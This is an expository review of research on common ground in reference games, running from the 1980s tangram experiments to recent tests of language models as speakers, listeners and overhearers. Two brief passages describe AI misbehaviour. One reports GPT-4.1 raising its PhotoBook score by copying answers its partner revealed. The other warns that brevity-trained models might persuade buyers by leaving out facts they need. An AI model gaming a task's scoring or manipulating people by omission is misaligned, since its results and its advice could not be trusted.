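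Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs made the game harder and let both players talk freely. Eight pairs of Stanford undergraduates took part. The two players sat at tables with an opaque screen between them, each with the same twelve cards showing tangrams, vaguely human figures made from seven simple shapes. The matcher had to put the cards in the same order as the director's. Each pair played six rounds in about 25 minutes, with the same figures in a new order each time. The pairs misplaced only 2 percent of the figures.

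One director first said that a figure looked like "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". In the second round the director called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising tone that invited the matcher to object. The third description was the same without the question, the fourth was "the ice skater" with a few words around it, and by the sixth round it was just "the ice skater". Besides getting shorter, the description changed from "a person" to "the person" after one round. The director had first proposed a way of seeing the figure, then relied on the matcher seeing it that way.

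Across all the pairs, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and most of the drop came between the first round and the second. Their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The simplest exchange, in which the director names the figure and the matcher says something like "okay", accounted for 18 percent of placements in the first round and 84 percent in the last.

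Elimination explains only part of the saving. Descriptions did get shorter within each round because a director with three cards left has less to distinguish than one with twelve. But if elimination were the only cause, it should have helped as much in round six as in round one. Each step along the row saved 4.6 words in the first round and 0.4 in the last. By then the directors had a phrase for each figure that the matcher had already accepted, and it hardly mattered which other cards were left.

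The matchers did much of this work. When one director said "the rabbit" and the matcher answered only with a drawn-out "uh", the director added that the rabbit was asleep and described its ears and head. When another director couldn't find a word, the matcher supplied it ("Chair"). An account based only on what the speaker says would leave out both contributions.

### What the partner already knows

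In 1987 Ellen Isaacs and Clark asked pairs of people to arrange pictures of New York landmarks. Unlike the tangram players, who started out equally ignorant, some participants knew the city and others did not, and they were paired in various combinations. Partners worked out each other's expertise almost at once from the conversation. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, write that directors used bare place names once they believed their partner was a fellow New Yorker, and fuller descriptions for other people. Experts also taught novices the names of buildings by describing them, and the pairs became more efficient as the novices began to use those names.

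People make this kind of estimate about strangers too, and the phrasing of a question can be enough to go on. In a field experiment that Clark and Bangerter describe, a student called Sam showed people on the Stanford campus a photograph of Ronald Reagan, then president, side by side with his budget director, David Stockman. When Sam asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", 80 percent said Reagan and the rest asked which man he meant. When he asked "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", nobody said Reagan, 20 percent said Stockman and the rest asked which man he meant. Afterwards, everyone could identify both men. They had chosen according to what Sam seemed to take for granted, and when that didn't settle it, most of them asked.

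### Hearing every word and still doing worse

In 1989, Schober and Clark tested whether someone who hears an entire conversation understands it as well as the person being addressed. Three strangers took part in each game. A director and a matcher arranged tangrams by talking, while a third person listened and tried to arrange the same figures without speaking. The overhearers listened to a recording in one version and sat in the same room in another. They heard everything the matcher heard and had the same background, but placed the figures less accurately.

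Schober and Clark's explanation is that only the matcher can stop the director. The director goes on as soon as the matcher is satisfied, whether or not the overhearer has followed, and nobody corrects the overhearer's misunderstandings. Another probable reason is that the pair settles on a description that suits the matcher's way of seeing the figure, which may not be the overhearer's.

Overhearers who joined in the third round did worse than those who listened from the beginning, as one would expect, since the later descriptions depend on the earlier ones. Other experimenters have since played recorded descriptions to new listeners, who do better when they hear the rounds in order than in reverse, and better with one pair's game than with a mixture from ten. Even so, these listeners choose correctly far more often than chance. "The ice skater" is a decent description of the figure even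 for someone who never agreed to it, so accuracy alone is weak evidence that two partners have any common ground about it.

### Pacts that outlast their need

In one of Brennan's studies with Clark, two people in different conversations had only a 10 percent chance of using the same term for the same ordinary object. Within a conversation, partners settle on one term and keep using it, which psychologists call lexical entrainment.

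In their 1996 experiments, Brennan and Clark investigated why. One group played with twelve pictures that included three shoes, so they needed a phrase like "the dress shoe". After a few rounds, the experimenters changed the pictures, leaving only that shoe. Anyone who says only as much as the situation requires should then have switched to "the shoe", as people who had only ever seen one shoe called it. But most of the first group kept saying "the dress shoe". The more firmly a pair had established the phrase, the longer they kept it, though directors tended to drop it when they got a new partner.

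Brennan and Clark say the partners had formed a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between particular people on how to think of a thing. A director typically starts with a hedge ("looks like", "sort of"), the matcher goes along with it, and the hedge disappears. If the director then called the ice skater "the ballerina", the matcher would think something was wrong with the ice skater. The agreement matters more than whether both people picture the thing the same way. For example, one pair never saw a particular tangram the same way, so the director called it "your monk and my machine gun" for the rest of the game.

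### Keysar's objection

Keysar (1997), in *Unconfounding Common Ground*, argued that many studies could not support their intended conclusions because any information two people share is also available to each of them individually. If a director says "the ice skater" in round six, it could be because both partners accept the phrase or because it is the first one that comes to the director's mind. To show that people use common ground, an experiment has to separate what is shared from what is merely familiar to the speaker.

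He and William Horton had just tried to do that with speakers. In their 1996 experiment, a speaker described a figure on a screen so that a listener could identify it. The speaker also saw a second figure of the same kind, such as a larger circle next to a small one, which the listener could sometimes see too. "The small circle" is helpful when both people can see the larger circle, but otherwise "small" compares the circle with something the listener doesn't know about. Speakers who had time mostly made this distinction, but those under time pressure used comparing words about as often in both cases. Horton and Keysar concluded that people plan what to say from their own point of view and then adjust it for the listener if they have time.

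Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, extended the argument to listeners, using a grid that has become the standard test. The grid is an upright set of pigeonholes holding everyday objects. The participant, as matcher, sees every object. The director sits on the other side, and some pigeonholes have backs that block the director's view. The matcher can see which pigeonholes are blocked. Suppose there are three candles of different sizes and the smallest is in a blocked pigeonhole. If the director asks the matcher to move "the small candle", this must mean the middle-sized one, because the director can see only the two larger candles.

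The experimenters recorded where the matchers looked. Matchers considered the smallest candle and occasionally reached for it. If they had searched only among objects that both partners knew about, it would have attracted no more attention than any other hidden object. Keysar and colleagues concluded that listeners start with whatever fits best from their own point of view, then use common ground to correct the result.

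Keysar, Barr and Shuhong Lin found higher error rates in 2003. The adult participants hid a roll of tape in a paper bag themselves, so they knew the director hadn't seen it. A few minutes later, the director asked for "the tape", meaning a cassette that both could see. Of the participants, 71 percent tried to move the bag at least once, and 46 percent did so at least half the time.

### The replies

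The grid has a weakness as a test of *when* people use common ground. The hidden candle is the smallest, so it fits the words "small candle" better than the correct one does. Matchers have to reject the better fit, and they could be drawn to it even if they considered the director's view from the start.

Joy Hanna, Michael Tanenhaus and John Trueswell removed that imbalance in 2003 by making the two candidates identical, for example two red triangles. In one condition both partners knew about both triangles, and in the other only the listener knew about the second. Listeners were more likely to look at the shared triangle from the start, though the secret one still interfered somewhat. In a second experiment the speaker was mistaken about the objects on display, and listeners quickly used that mistaken view to work out what the speaker meant. Hanna and colleagues concluded that common ground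 has an immediate effect but doesn't completely block other information, because listeners weigh it at the same time as several other sources of evidence.

Experimenters have also found this early sensitivity in children of five and six. That is a problem for the idea that people are egocentric by default and learn to correct themselves, because young children should then show the egocentric default most clearly.

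Both sides accept that adults can use what their partner knows and that their own knowledge sometimes intrudes. They disagree about whether people use their partner's knowledge from the start or only later, as a correction. Tanenhaus, who opposed the egocentric account, still calls the evidence for egocentric behaviour "striking" in *Common ground and perspective-taking in real-time language processing*, the abstract of an invited talk. The grid results seem to be solid evidence of how often people make these errors, but they are much weaker evidence about the order of events in the mind.

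A parallel argument concerns pacts, the agreements partners reach on what to call things. In 2002 Barr and Keysar had a speaker and a listener settle on names for some objects, then brought in a new speaker who used the same names. Listeners found the objects just as quickly as they had with the first speaker. If the names belonged to an agreement with that speaker, hearing them from someone else might have surprised the listeners. They seemed simply to have learned which name went with which object.

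Metzing and Brennan (2003), in *When conceptual pacts are broken*, tested the opposite case, in which a speaker stops using the agreed name. After a pair had settled on a name such as "the shiny cylinder", listeners were slow to look at the object if the same speaker suddenly called it "the silver pipe", apparently because a change of name suggested a different object. There was no such delay when a new speaker said "the silver pipe". The old name worked equally well from either speaker, as in Barr and Keysar's experiment. The two results are compatible because an established name can help listeners whoever says it, while a new name slows them only when it comes from the speaker who agreed to the old one.

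An experiment that changed the partner also answers Keysar's objection about speakers. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) had directors finish the tangram game with one matcher and start again with another, who had either sat in on the first game or knew nothing about it. Directors went back to long descriptions for the newcomers but could be much briefer with those who had sat in, even though the directors were equally familiar with the figures in both cases.

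Galati and Brennan got a similar result with stories. Twenty speakers each told the story of the same Road Runner cartoon three times, twice to one listener and once to another. They gave fewer events, fewer words and less detail when the listener had already heard the story. If they had shortened it only because they were tired of it, the order of tellings would have mattered and the listener wouldn't. When the experimenters played short stretches of the recordings to other people, the same words were easier to make out if the speaker had said them to a new listener. This satisfies Keysar's own criterion about as well as any experiment does, although it doesn't rule out that some of the shortening also suits the speaker.

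### Could it all be priming?

Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed a simpler explanation in 2004. Hearing a word or sentence pattern makes a person more likely to use it soon afterwards, which psychologists call priming. Pickering and Garrod argued that this happens at every level of language and that alignment at one level encourages it at the others. On this account, partners end up with similar words, similar grammar and eventually a similar picture of the situation, without either of them working out what the other believes. They fall back on explicit reasoning about each other when the conversation goes wrong.

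Garrod and Anthony Anderson had earlier studied pairs who had to tell each other their positions in a maze. The pairs could describe a position in several ways, such as by tracing a path or by counting rows and columns. Partners settled on the same scheme, but seldom by discussing it.

Priming surely explains some of the repetition, but it explains the shortening less well. Someone who has just said and heard "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" has practiced the whole phrase, so priming gives no obvious reason to drop most of the words. It also doesn't explain why speakers tended to stop saying "the dress shoe" with a new partner, even though they had said it as often as before.

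Wu and Cai also cite more direct evidence, including a 2006 experiment in which people typed to a computer partner that a start-up screen presented as either a basic program or an advanced one. People reused its words more when they thought it was basic. Similarly, adults reuse the expressions of a child or a non-native speaker more than those of a native adult. Priming alone should have produced the same amount of reuse, so people must also have been choosing words that they thought the partner could handle. Counts of shared vocabulary in conversations between people and machines will therefore depend partly on what the user thinks of the machine.

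### Beyond the objects under discussion

A pact could be no more than a private nickname. Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, checked whether it also changes how the partners describe things they have never talked about. They had 151 pairs, a great many more than the eight of 1986. The game had three parts, in which the players typed:

1. Each player, alone, described 20 tangrams.
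2. The pair played a reference game with 10 other tangrams for five rounds, swapping roles each round. Five of the tangrams came up every round and the other five only once.
3. Both players described the original 20 tangrams again, this time for each other, but with no replies or corrections.

The researchers had arranged the figures in groups of three that looked alike. Two from each group appeared in the first and last parts, and the third appeared in the game. If a pair had agreed in the game that one figure was "a man", the last part tested whether both partners would see a man in its two lookalikes.

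The game's results matched those from 1986, and tangrams that appeared only once served as a control. Words and response times fell and accuracy rose much more for the repeated tangrams, so general practice and boredom can't explain the changes. Descriptions of undiscussed tangrams also became more alike. Ji and colleagues measured this by having a language model convert each description into a list of numbers and comparing the lists, on a scale where identical descriptions score 1. The average gain was 0.03. Descriptions were most alike for new tangrams that closely resembled one from the game, and the similarity fell off steeply as the resemblance decreased.

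That gain is small, and its cause is less certain than the paper's title suggests. If the pacts caused it, the lookalikes of repeated tangrams should have gained more than those of tangrams that came up once. They did gain slightly more, but the range of plausible values for the difference included zero. Ji and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 15.5 in favour of the difference and call this strong evidence, but it is just the 94 percent probability they give for the predicted direction, expressed as odds. The pairs did become more alike, and repeated agreement probably contributed, but some of the change may come from having chatted with the same person for a while.

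### One calculation for speaking and listening

Wu and Cai's 2026 paper proposes a way to combine results that psychologists have mostly collected separately for speakers and for listeners. It reports no new experiment. It starts from an oddity in how people treat a partner who they think has a limited command of the language. As listeners, they rely less on the partner's exact words, but as speakers, they choose their own words more carefully.

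On their model a person keeps three kinds of estimate about the partner. Identity covers what this partner is likely to say and which forms they are likely to use. Fidelity is how reliably the partner's words match their meaning, and knowledge is how much they are likely to know. A listener then combines two things:

P(message | words, partner) ∝ P(words | message, partner) × P(message | partner)

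The left side is how likely it is that the partner meant a message, given what they said. The first factor on the right is how likely this partner is to use those words for that message, and the second is how likely they are to mean it at all.

One sentence from the reviewed experiments is "the mother gave the candle the daughter". Either the speaker means that a candle received a daughter, or the speaker has left out "to". In an invented example, the strange message has a prior probability of 1 percent, and someone who meant it would use these words 90 percent of the time. A native speaker who meant the sensible message would leave out "to" once in 200 sentences, and a learner once in 20. The chance that the speaker meant the sensible message is then about 35 percent for the native speaker and 85 percent for the learner. In the actual experiment, listeners chose the sensible reading more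 often when the speaker had a strong foreign accent.

The speaker makes the same calculation too, weighing whether a phrase would let this partner recover the message against the effort of saying it. If a short phrase might not be enough, the speaker uses a longer one, which is why the New Yorkers said more to people from elsewhere.

In the model, people keep some picture of their partner, and the evidence for this includes very fast effects. Listeners' brain responses change within a few hundred milliseconds when a sentence doesn't suit the voice, such as when a man says he wishes he looked like Britney Spears. These effects don't settle the dispute about the grid, because recognising what sort of person is speaking is easier than remembering, at the right moment, which candle this person can't see. Wu and Cai also offer their split between fidelity and knowledge as a conjecture, and researchers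 have yet to test its different predictions for language learners, children and artificial partners.

### What to measure, and against whom

The same games work with a machine in either seat, and the experiments offer five things to count.

| Measure | Human pairs | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs: 2 percent of figures misplaced | Outsiders also beat chance, so a high score doesn't show common ground |
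| Words per item | 41 in the first round, 8 in the sixth | Compare with items that come up only once, to rule out general practice |
| Turns per item | 3.7 for the director, falling to about 1 | A typed turn costs more than a spoken one, so the starting point will differ |
| Reuse of terms | Partners keep a term even when a shorter one would do | Copying the partner's last message produces reuse too |
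| Cost of changing partner | Long descriptions come back for a newcomer | Needs a second partner, and a record of who was there for what |

The last of these is the most informative and the hardest to collect. A system that has only learned which phrase goes with which figure will do well on the first four. To do well on the fifth, it has to keep track of whom it agreed the phrase with and give a new user the full description. A test with one partner can't detect whether it does this.

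Human results are a poor pass mark for dialogue systems, however. Most of the classic results come from a handful of students at one university, who talked about odd shapes with nothing at stake. People also make many errors in judging what a partner can and can't see, where one might expect them to be far ahead of models. Nearly half of the participants in the tape experiment went for the wrong object, the paper bag, at least half the time, so a model that did the same would be making a common human error.

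People also miss larger failures. Galantucci and Roberts (2014), in *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry*, had people chat by text and repeatedly crossed two unrelated conversations, so that each person received messages meant for somebody else. Between 27 and 42 percent of participants did not notice. They had presumably assumed each stray reply was relevant and supplied a connection themselves, as cooperative listeners usually do. So a human partner's failure to object is poor evidence that a machine has understood.

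## Reference games played by language models

By 2024 the leading chat models could take in pictures as well as text, so researchers could test them as speaker or listener in a reference game. In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) tested GPT-4 with vision, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, Claude 3 Opus, and two open models, IDEFICS and LLaVA. Each game used four similar photographs, and each photograph was the target six times. The model's input included the conversation history, so it could look up what it had called a picture before and whether that had worked.

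As directors, the models behaved differently from people. Given only the rules, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer descriptions as the game went on and kept introducing new words for pictures they had already described. IDEFICS and LLaVA mostly repeated themselves. Hua and Artzi then tried stronger prompts. A paraphrase of Grice's maxim of quantity made GPT-4 and Claude briefer, and an instruction to shorten every message worked on Gemini too, but the wording still kept changing. The three models settled on short, stable descriptions only when the prompt also told them to reuse their earlier words and to stop changing a message once it could get no shorter.

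GPT-4 did much better as a matcher. Working from recorded human descriptions, it became more accurate over the game, much as a human matcher does, even though the descriptions got shorter.

A matcher in these games could only pick a picture, and could not talk back as the tangram players of 1986 did.

### People and GPT-5.2 in both seats

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, had 89 pairs play the whole game by typed chat. LVLMs are large vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text. In 32 pairs both players were people. In 22 a person directed OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in 17 GPT-5.2 directed a person, and in 18 two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other. Each pair played four rounds with the same roles and the same 12 baskets, reordered each round. Baskets suit the game because few everyday names distinguish one from another.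 The matcher also had extra baskets as decoys. Players could send as many messages as they liked, and the human players knew their partner might be a person or an AI, but not which.

GPT-5.2 got the same instructions as the people, the full conversation history, and some advice on conversation, such as to be concise. Zeng and colleagues switched off its built-in reasoning to keep its answers quick, but still prompted it to write down some reasoning before each message.

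Besides accuracy, words and turns, they measured lexical entrainment. For each basket, they took the content words of the director's description (leaving out words like "the" and "with") and compared them with the previous round's:

overlap in round i = content words shared by the descriptions in rounds i − 1 and i ÷ content words in the description in round i

Suppose a director first says "the tall brown wicker hamper with loop handles", which has six content words. The table shows three descriptions the director might give in the next round. It also includes the Jaccard index, another common measure, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two descriptions.

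| Second description | Overlap | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| the hamper with loop handles | 3 ÷ 3 = 1.00 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50 |
| the tall brown wicker hamper with loop handles | 6 ÷ 6 = 1.00 | 6 ÷ 6 = 1.00 |
| the woven laundry bin with loop handles | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40 | 2 ÷ 9 = 0.22 |

The shortened and repeated descriptions both have an overlap of 1, but only the shortened one looks like the start of a pact. Zeng and colleagues therefore interpret overlap together with length. The Jaccard index is worse for this purpose because it ranks the repetition above the shortening.

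| Director and matcher | Accuracy | Words per round | Turns per round | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 80 percent, rising to over 90 | Roughly 450 at first, then about 75 fewer each round | About 4 fewer each round | Above 50 percent |
| Person directs GPT-5.2 | Lowest of the four at first, with no gain | Most of the four | Most of the four, falling slightly | Low |
| GPT-5.2 directs person | 85 percent, falling about 15 points a round | About twice the human pairs' at first, with no reliable fall | Like the human pairs' at first, then flat | Like the human pairs' in round 2, then falling |
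| Two copies of GPT-5.2 | 92 percent, falling to 77 | About 1,400 throughout | About 29 throughout | 60 percent or more |

The transcripts help explain these figures. One human pair came to call a basket the "scary rodent", and another referred to "the one we worked hard on last time". Human matchers mostly answered "ok" or "got it". GPT-5.2 as matcher tended to repeat the director's entire description back, and in some games it ended every turn with a request for confirmation. People repeat telephone numbers back to each other, but GPT-5.2 did this with every basket, including ones the pair had placed correctly in earlier rounds.

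In one game, a person directing GPT-5.2 adopted the model's phrase for a basket, "little feet", but the model kept bringing back other details from earlier rounds, such as "red eyes". Human matchers had a harder time when GPT-5.2 was the director. It sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, described the wrong basket, or added new phrases to a description that had worked. When one matcher pointed out that a basket was already in place, the model replied "got it" but told the matcher to move it. Some matchers asked clarifying questions at first and then gave up.

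On a five-point scale for qualities such as capability, helpfulness and adaptability, people gave human partners average scores of 4.25 to 4.88 and GPT-5.2 scores of 2.1 to 3.2.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 "showed no hint of any ability to build common ground". The descriptions did not get shorter, which supports this conclusion. The falling accuracy is weaker support, because much of the drop came from the director losing its place in a list of twelve. That mistake is more basic than failing to form a pact, and a player who remembered every agreed name could still make it.

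Zeng and colleagues' follow-up games support the same conclusion, though they ran each variation only once or twice, between two models, so one misplaced basket moves a score by four to eight points. Without the conversational advice, the accuracy of two copies of GPT-5.2 still fell from 100 percent to 75. At low, medium and high reasoning settings, they scored 92, 92 and 100 percent in the last round. Zeng and colleagues stress that accuracy didn't rise steadily, but the decline disappeared, and pairs that start at 92 percent or more have little room to improve. The games stayed long, at over 1,100 words in the last round. But at the high setting, the number of content words in the descriptions fell by half, from 663 to 327, which may be the beginning of human-like shortening.

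Pairs of different models did badly. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro fell to 50 percent by the last round, whichever of them directed. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ended at 8 percent when GPT-5.2 directed, but rose from 33 to 63 percent when Claude did. These models all came out in 2025. The stronger models available now may well keep their place in a list better, but it is harder to guess whether they also shorten their descriptions for a partner.

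### Partners who see the same thing

Two copies of a model can also improve during a game. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested GPT-5 in October 2025 with reasoning set to low. Pairs went through the same ten tangrams five times and swapped roles after every figure. The director sent one description, the matcher chose a figure, and both then learned whether the choice was right.

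| Pair | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, later | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81 percent | 93 percent in round 5 | 20, falling to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56 percent | 86 percent in round 2, 99 percent by round 4 | 58, falling to 56 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54 percent | About 70 percent in round 5 | About 30 in round 5 |

The accuracy of model pairs fell in Zeng and colleagues' experiment but rose to almost 100 percent in Jones and colleagues'. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Jones and colleagues asked for one figure at a time, so GPT-5 didn't have to keep its place in a list. They also gave feedback after every choice, which showed which descriptions had worked, and left some reasoning on.

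The most interesting part of this result is that two copies of GPT-5 misunderstood each other almost half the time in the first round. They can't have succeeded later only because they describe figures in the same way, so they must have used what happened in the game. Jones and colleagues also report that the model pairs had about twice the overlap of the human pairs by the end, but they measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which penalizes people for dropping words.

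Mixed pairs did worst, probably because the two players saw the figures differently. In human pairs, 68 percent of descriptions were analogies like "the ice skater", against 5 percent in GPT-5 pairs, which tended to describe the figures' geometry. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with a prompt that told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its messages very short and shorten them as the game went on. Messages in its games with people were then as short as those in games between people. Accuracy and the overlap improved a little but stayed well below the levels of human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt, however, became brief and very accurate.

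So GPT-5 can be brief and build on earlier turns, but it still interprets descriptions from another copy of itself more accurately than descriptions from a person. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need a similar way of interpreting the figures before they can agree on names for them. This fits the poor results Zeng and colleagues got when they mixed models from different companies. It also complicates the use of model pairs as a cheap substitute for human testers, since a model that succeeds with a copy of itself can still fail with a user.

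### Shared words without a shared history

Two strangers will share some words just because they are describing the same object. Measuring how much of a pair's overlap comes from talking to each other means comparing them with speakers who described the same objects at the same stage of a game, but to different partners. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) makes such pairs from recorded games.

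The 42 human games were spoken and came from an existing collection. One player described a highlighted piece on a board of 20 coloured tangram pieces, the other had to pick it out, and they swapped roles after each success. Wang and colleagues had 45 pairs of GPT-5 (August 2025 version, high reasoning) play the same game in text. Each piece carried a two-letter tag so that the model could name its choice. A game ended if the describer gave the tag away, which is one reason the GPT-5 games were shorter, averaging 20 pieces, against 78 for people.

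GPT-5 pairs found the right piece 95.03 percent of the time, compared with 99.79 percent for people. People needed about five turns per piece at the start and about two by the middle of the game, while GPT-5 needed about two throughout. Late in the game, people used about 30 percent as many content words per piece as at the start, while GPT-5 used about 90 percent as many. GPT-5 also made more mistakes as its games went on.

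Wang and colleagues call their artificial pairs pseudo-dyads, a dyad being a pair. They built them like this:

1. Take a stretch of conversation about one piece from a real pair, A.
2. Search the other real pairs for a stretch about the same piece, at a similar point in the game and, where possible, with a similar number of turns and the same outcome.
3. Choose the pair, B, that gives the best set of matches, and put A's and B's stretches together as if their speakers had been partners.
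4. Measure the shared wording exactly as for a real pair.

A pseudo-dyad pairs two speakers who played the game, but not with each other. Wang and colleagues counted the turns with at least one word or phrase that both partners used, leaving out very common words. They treated near-equivalents such as "the angular piece" and "angular shape" as the same phrase.

In real human pairs, about one turn in five contained shared wording. The odds were 6.85 times as high as in human pseudo-dyads, which implies a rate of about one turn in 28 for the pseudo-dyads. For GPT-5, about 98 percent of turns contained shared wording in both real pairs and pseudo-dyads. The odds ratio was 1.26, with a plausible range from 0.99 to 1.61, which includes 1, or no difference.

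Raw overlap was 98 percent for GPT-5 and 20 percent for people, but this exaggerates how much more GPT-5 adapts to its partner. Much of the gap comes from length, since GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 words and people's about 7. If, for illustration, each word had a 5 percent chance of matching something the partner says, a 7-word turn would contain a match 30 percent of the time and a 59-word turn 95 percent of the time, even if the speakers had never met.

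The negative finding about GPT-5 is also weakened because 98 percent of turns overlap in pseudo-dyads. Real pairs can't score noticeably higher, so this measure could not have detected partner-specific wording in GPT-5 even if there had been some. A second measure, the amount of shared wording in each stretch, was modestly higher for real GPT-5 pairs than for pseudo-dyads in the middle of the game. GPT-5 pairs also mentioned each piece less often than people did, 1.7 times on average against 3.9, so they had fewer chances to settle on a name. The study shows convincingly that overlap needs a control of this kind and that GPT-5 didn't shorten its descriptions. It leaves open whether GPT-5 adapts its wording to a partner in ways that long descriptions hide.

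### Good scores and poor overhearing

A model can also score well for reasons other than understanding. In the PhotoBook game, two players each have some photographs and chat to find out which ones they share. *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) compares recorded human games with games played by GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each of which played 50 games with a copy of itself. Over three rounds, people scored 16.6 out of 18 on average, using 338 words in 74 short turns. GPT-4.1 scored 15.0, using 800 words in 15 turns. The other two models scored 13.5 and 12.6.

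GPT-4.1 owed some of its score to copying. The players sometimes revealed their answers, such as "common, different, common", and their partners gave the same ones. This helps only when both players have the same correct answers, as they did in 56 of the 150 rounds. GPT-4.1 scored 1.1 points out of 6 higher in those rounds than in the others, while people scored less than 0.1 higher. When Imai and colleagues told GPT-4.1 not to reveal or hint at its guesses, the advantage dropped to 0.26 points.

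Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on the basket experiment, had earlier tested models as overhearers in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*. They used recordings from 2001 in which ten pairs of students matched pictures of dogs and baskets over four rounds, with no final errors. Seven models read the transcripts and tried to put the same pictures in order. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got between 46 and 77 percent right, depending on the round and the pictures. Three open models got between 4 and 43 percent. None of the seven improved consistently as it read more rounds by the same pair.

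In Schober and Clark's 1989 experiment, people who overheard the whole game were about 80 percent accurate at the start and about 90 percent accurate by the fourth round. Those who came in at the third round were 68 to 73 percent accurate. The models had an advantage over both groups because they could read the whole transcript of a round before placing any picture. The human figures come from tangrams, however, so the size of the gap between people and models is uncertain. The models' lack of improvement is stronger evidence than the gap, because a reader who had learned the pair's names for things should have become more accurate. GPT-4 did improve in Hua and Artzi's games, where it chose from only four photographs and got feedback after each choice.

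### Does it matter that nothing rewards brevity?

People spend time and effort typing long descriptions, while models don't, and none of the main experiments gave the players a reason to be brief. A long description that succeeds the first time may therefore be a sensible choice for two models, and they may have failed to shorten it only because nobody asked them to.

Wang and colleagues, who built the pseudo-dyads, deliberately left out any penalty for length because the people in the original game had none. They accept that this may explain why GPT-5's descriptions stayed long, but argue that it can't explain why its wording was no closer to its real partner's than to a stranger's. Their measure had no room to show such a difference, which weakens this argument. People and models also had different incentives despite having the same instructions, because people get tired of typing.

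The experiments with prompts test the objection better. In 2024, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude shortened their messages when Hua and Artzi told them to, and GPT-5 did the same when Jones and colleagues told it to. Imai and colleagues revised the prompt for GPT-4.1, partly by adding that shorter dialogues would score higher, and its words and turns then fell from round to round, though less steeply than people's. Because these models could be brief when prompted, a growing or constant word count is poor evidence that a model can't use common ground.

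The objection doesn't explain why GPT-5 still did worse with human partners than people did with each other, even after its messages had become as short as theirs. It also doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 described the wrong basket.

### Training models to shorten

A prompt that explains how to play a reference game doesn't help in other conversations. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, tried to train a general habit of shortening repeated references. They used software to find places in 2,000 television scripts where characters mention the same thing repeatedly, and turned these into about 21,000 pairs of a better and a worse continuation. When a character mentions something again, the training favours the script's shorter phrase over the full original one. For a first mention it favours the full phrase, so that the model doesn't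 begin with shorthand its partner has never heard. The model also learns to produce a special marker before it mentions something again.

The trained models played a game that was not part of their training. The speaker describes one of four household objects, such as a dustpan, without using its name, and GPT-4o-mini guesses which one it is. From the first repetition to the sixth, messages from Google's Gemma (9 billion parameters) shrank from 42.1 characters to 31.0 (26 percent), and those from Meta's Llama (8 billion) shrank from 48.4 to 41.6 (14 percent). Accuracy rose as the messages shrank. The untrained versions didn't become more efficient, and neither did GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a test of general ability, Gemma gained 0.2 points and Llama lost 0.8, so the training did little harm.

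People shortened their descriptions to 17.3 characters, but this figure leaves out the 35.5 percent of human speakers who kept changing their descriptions. Hua and colleagues think these people misread the instructions as requiring them to vary their wording. That may be right, but the exclusion means the models were compared only with people who settled on a name.

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, used no human conversations for this step. They trained a speaker model on the results of thousands of rounds played with a listener model. At each step the speaker, a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, produced four descriptions, and the listener guessed from each. The training then favoured the shortest successful description over all longer or failed ones.

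Suppose that two of the four photographs show kites, and that the speaker produces these descriptions (the example is invented):

| Description | Words | Listener's guess |
|---|---|---|
| people flying kites on a wide beach at sunset | 9 | Right |
| the kites on the beach | 5 | Right |
| people flying kites outdoors | 4 | Wrong |
| kites | 1 | Wrong |

The method ranks "the kites on the beach" above the other three descriptions because it counts both success and length. Two of the descriptions worked, so success alone would produce a tie. Ranking by length alone would put "kites" first, even though it fits two pictures.

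The trained speaker then played with people, who had to click on the right picture. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41 percent shorter while the listeners' success rose by 16 percent. With tangrams, its messages became 29 percent shorter and success rose by 27 percent. By the end, people also responded faster to this speaker than to one trained only for success, whose messages grew 7 percent longer over the game. When Vaduguru and colleagues trained for shorter messages alone, with GPT-5-mini as the listener, accuracy dropped almost to chance.

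This is good evidence that the missing reward explains much of the models' lack of brevity. Training also improves on prompting, because the speaker learned to shorten its descriptions without instructions and people understood it. But people could respond only by clicking, so the model never had to adopt a name its partner proposed, and each game had the same listener throughout. Neither training study tested whether the model would return to a full description for someone who joined halfway, as people did in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's experiment. Vaduguru and colleagues also warn that a model that learns to succeed in as few words as possible might persuade someone to buy a product by leaving out things the buyer needs to know.

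### Writing the pacts down

A chat model has no separate list of what it and its partner have agreed to call things, only the conversation history. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (Bingham, 2026) describes a matcher that keeps such a list, divided into names it has settled, names still under negotiation, and names it has ruled out.

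When the director describes a tangram, the program checks which of the twelve figures the description could fit. If it fits one, the program records the name as settled. If it fits several, the program keeps them all as candidates and waits for the next message. If it fits none, the program rules the name out. For example, if "lady facing right" could fit figures B, F and K, and the next message, "diamond head", could fit C and F, the program settles on F because only F fits both.

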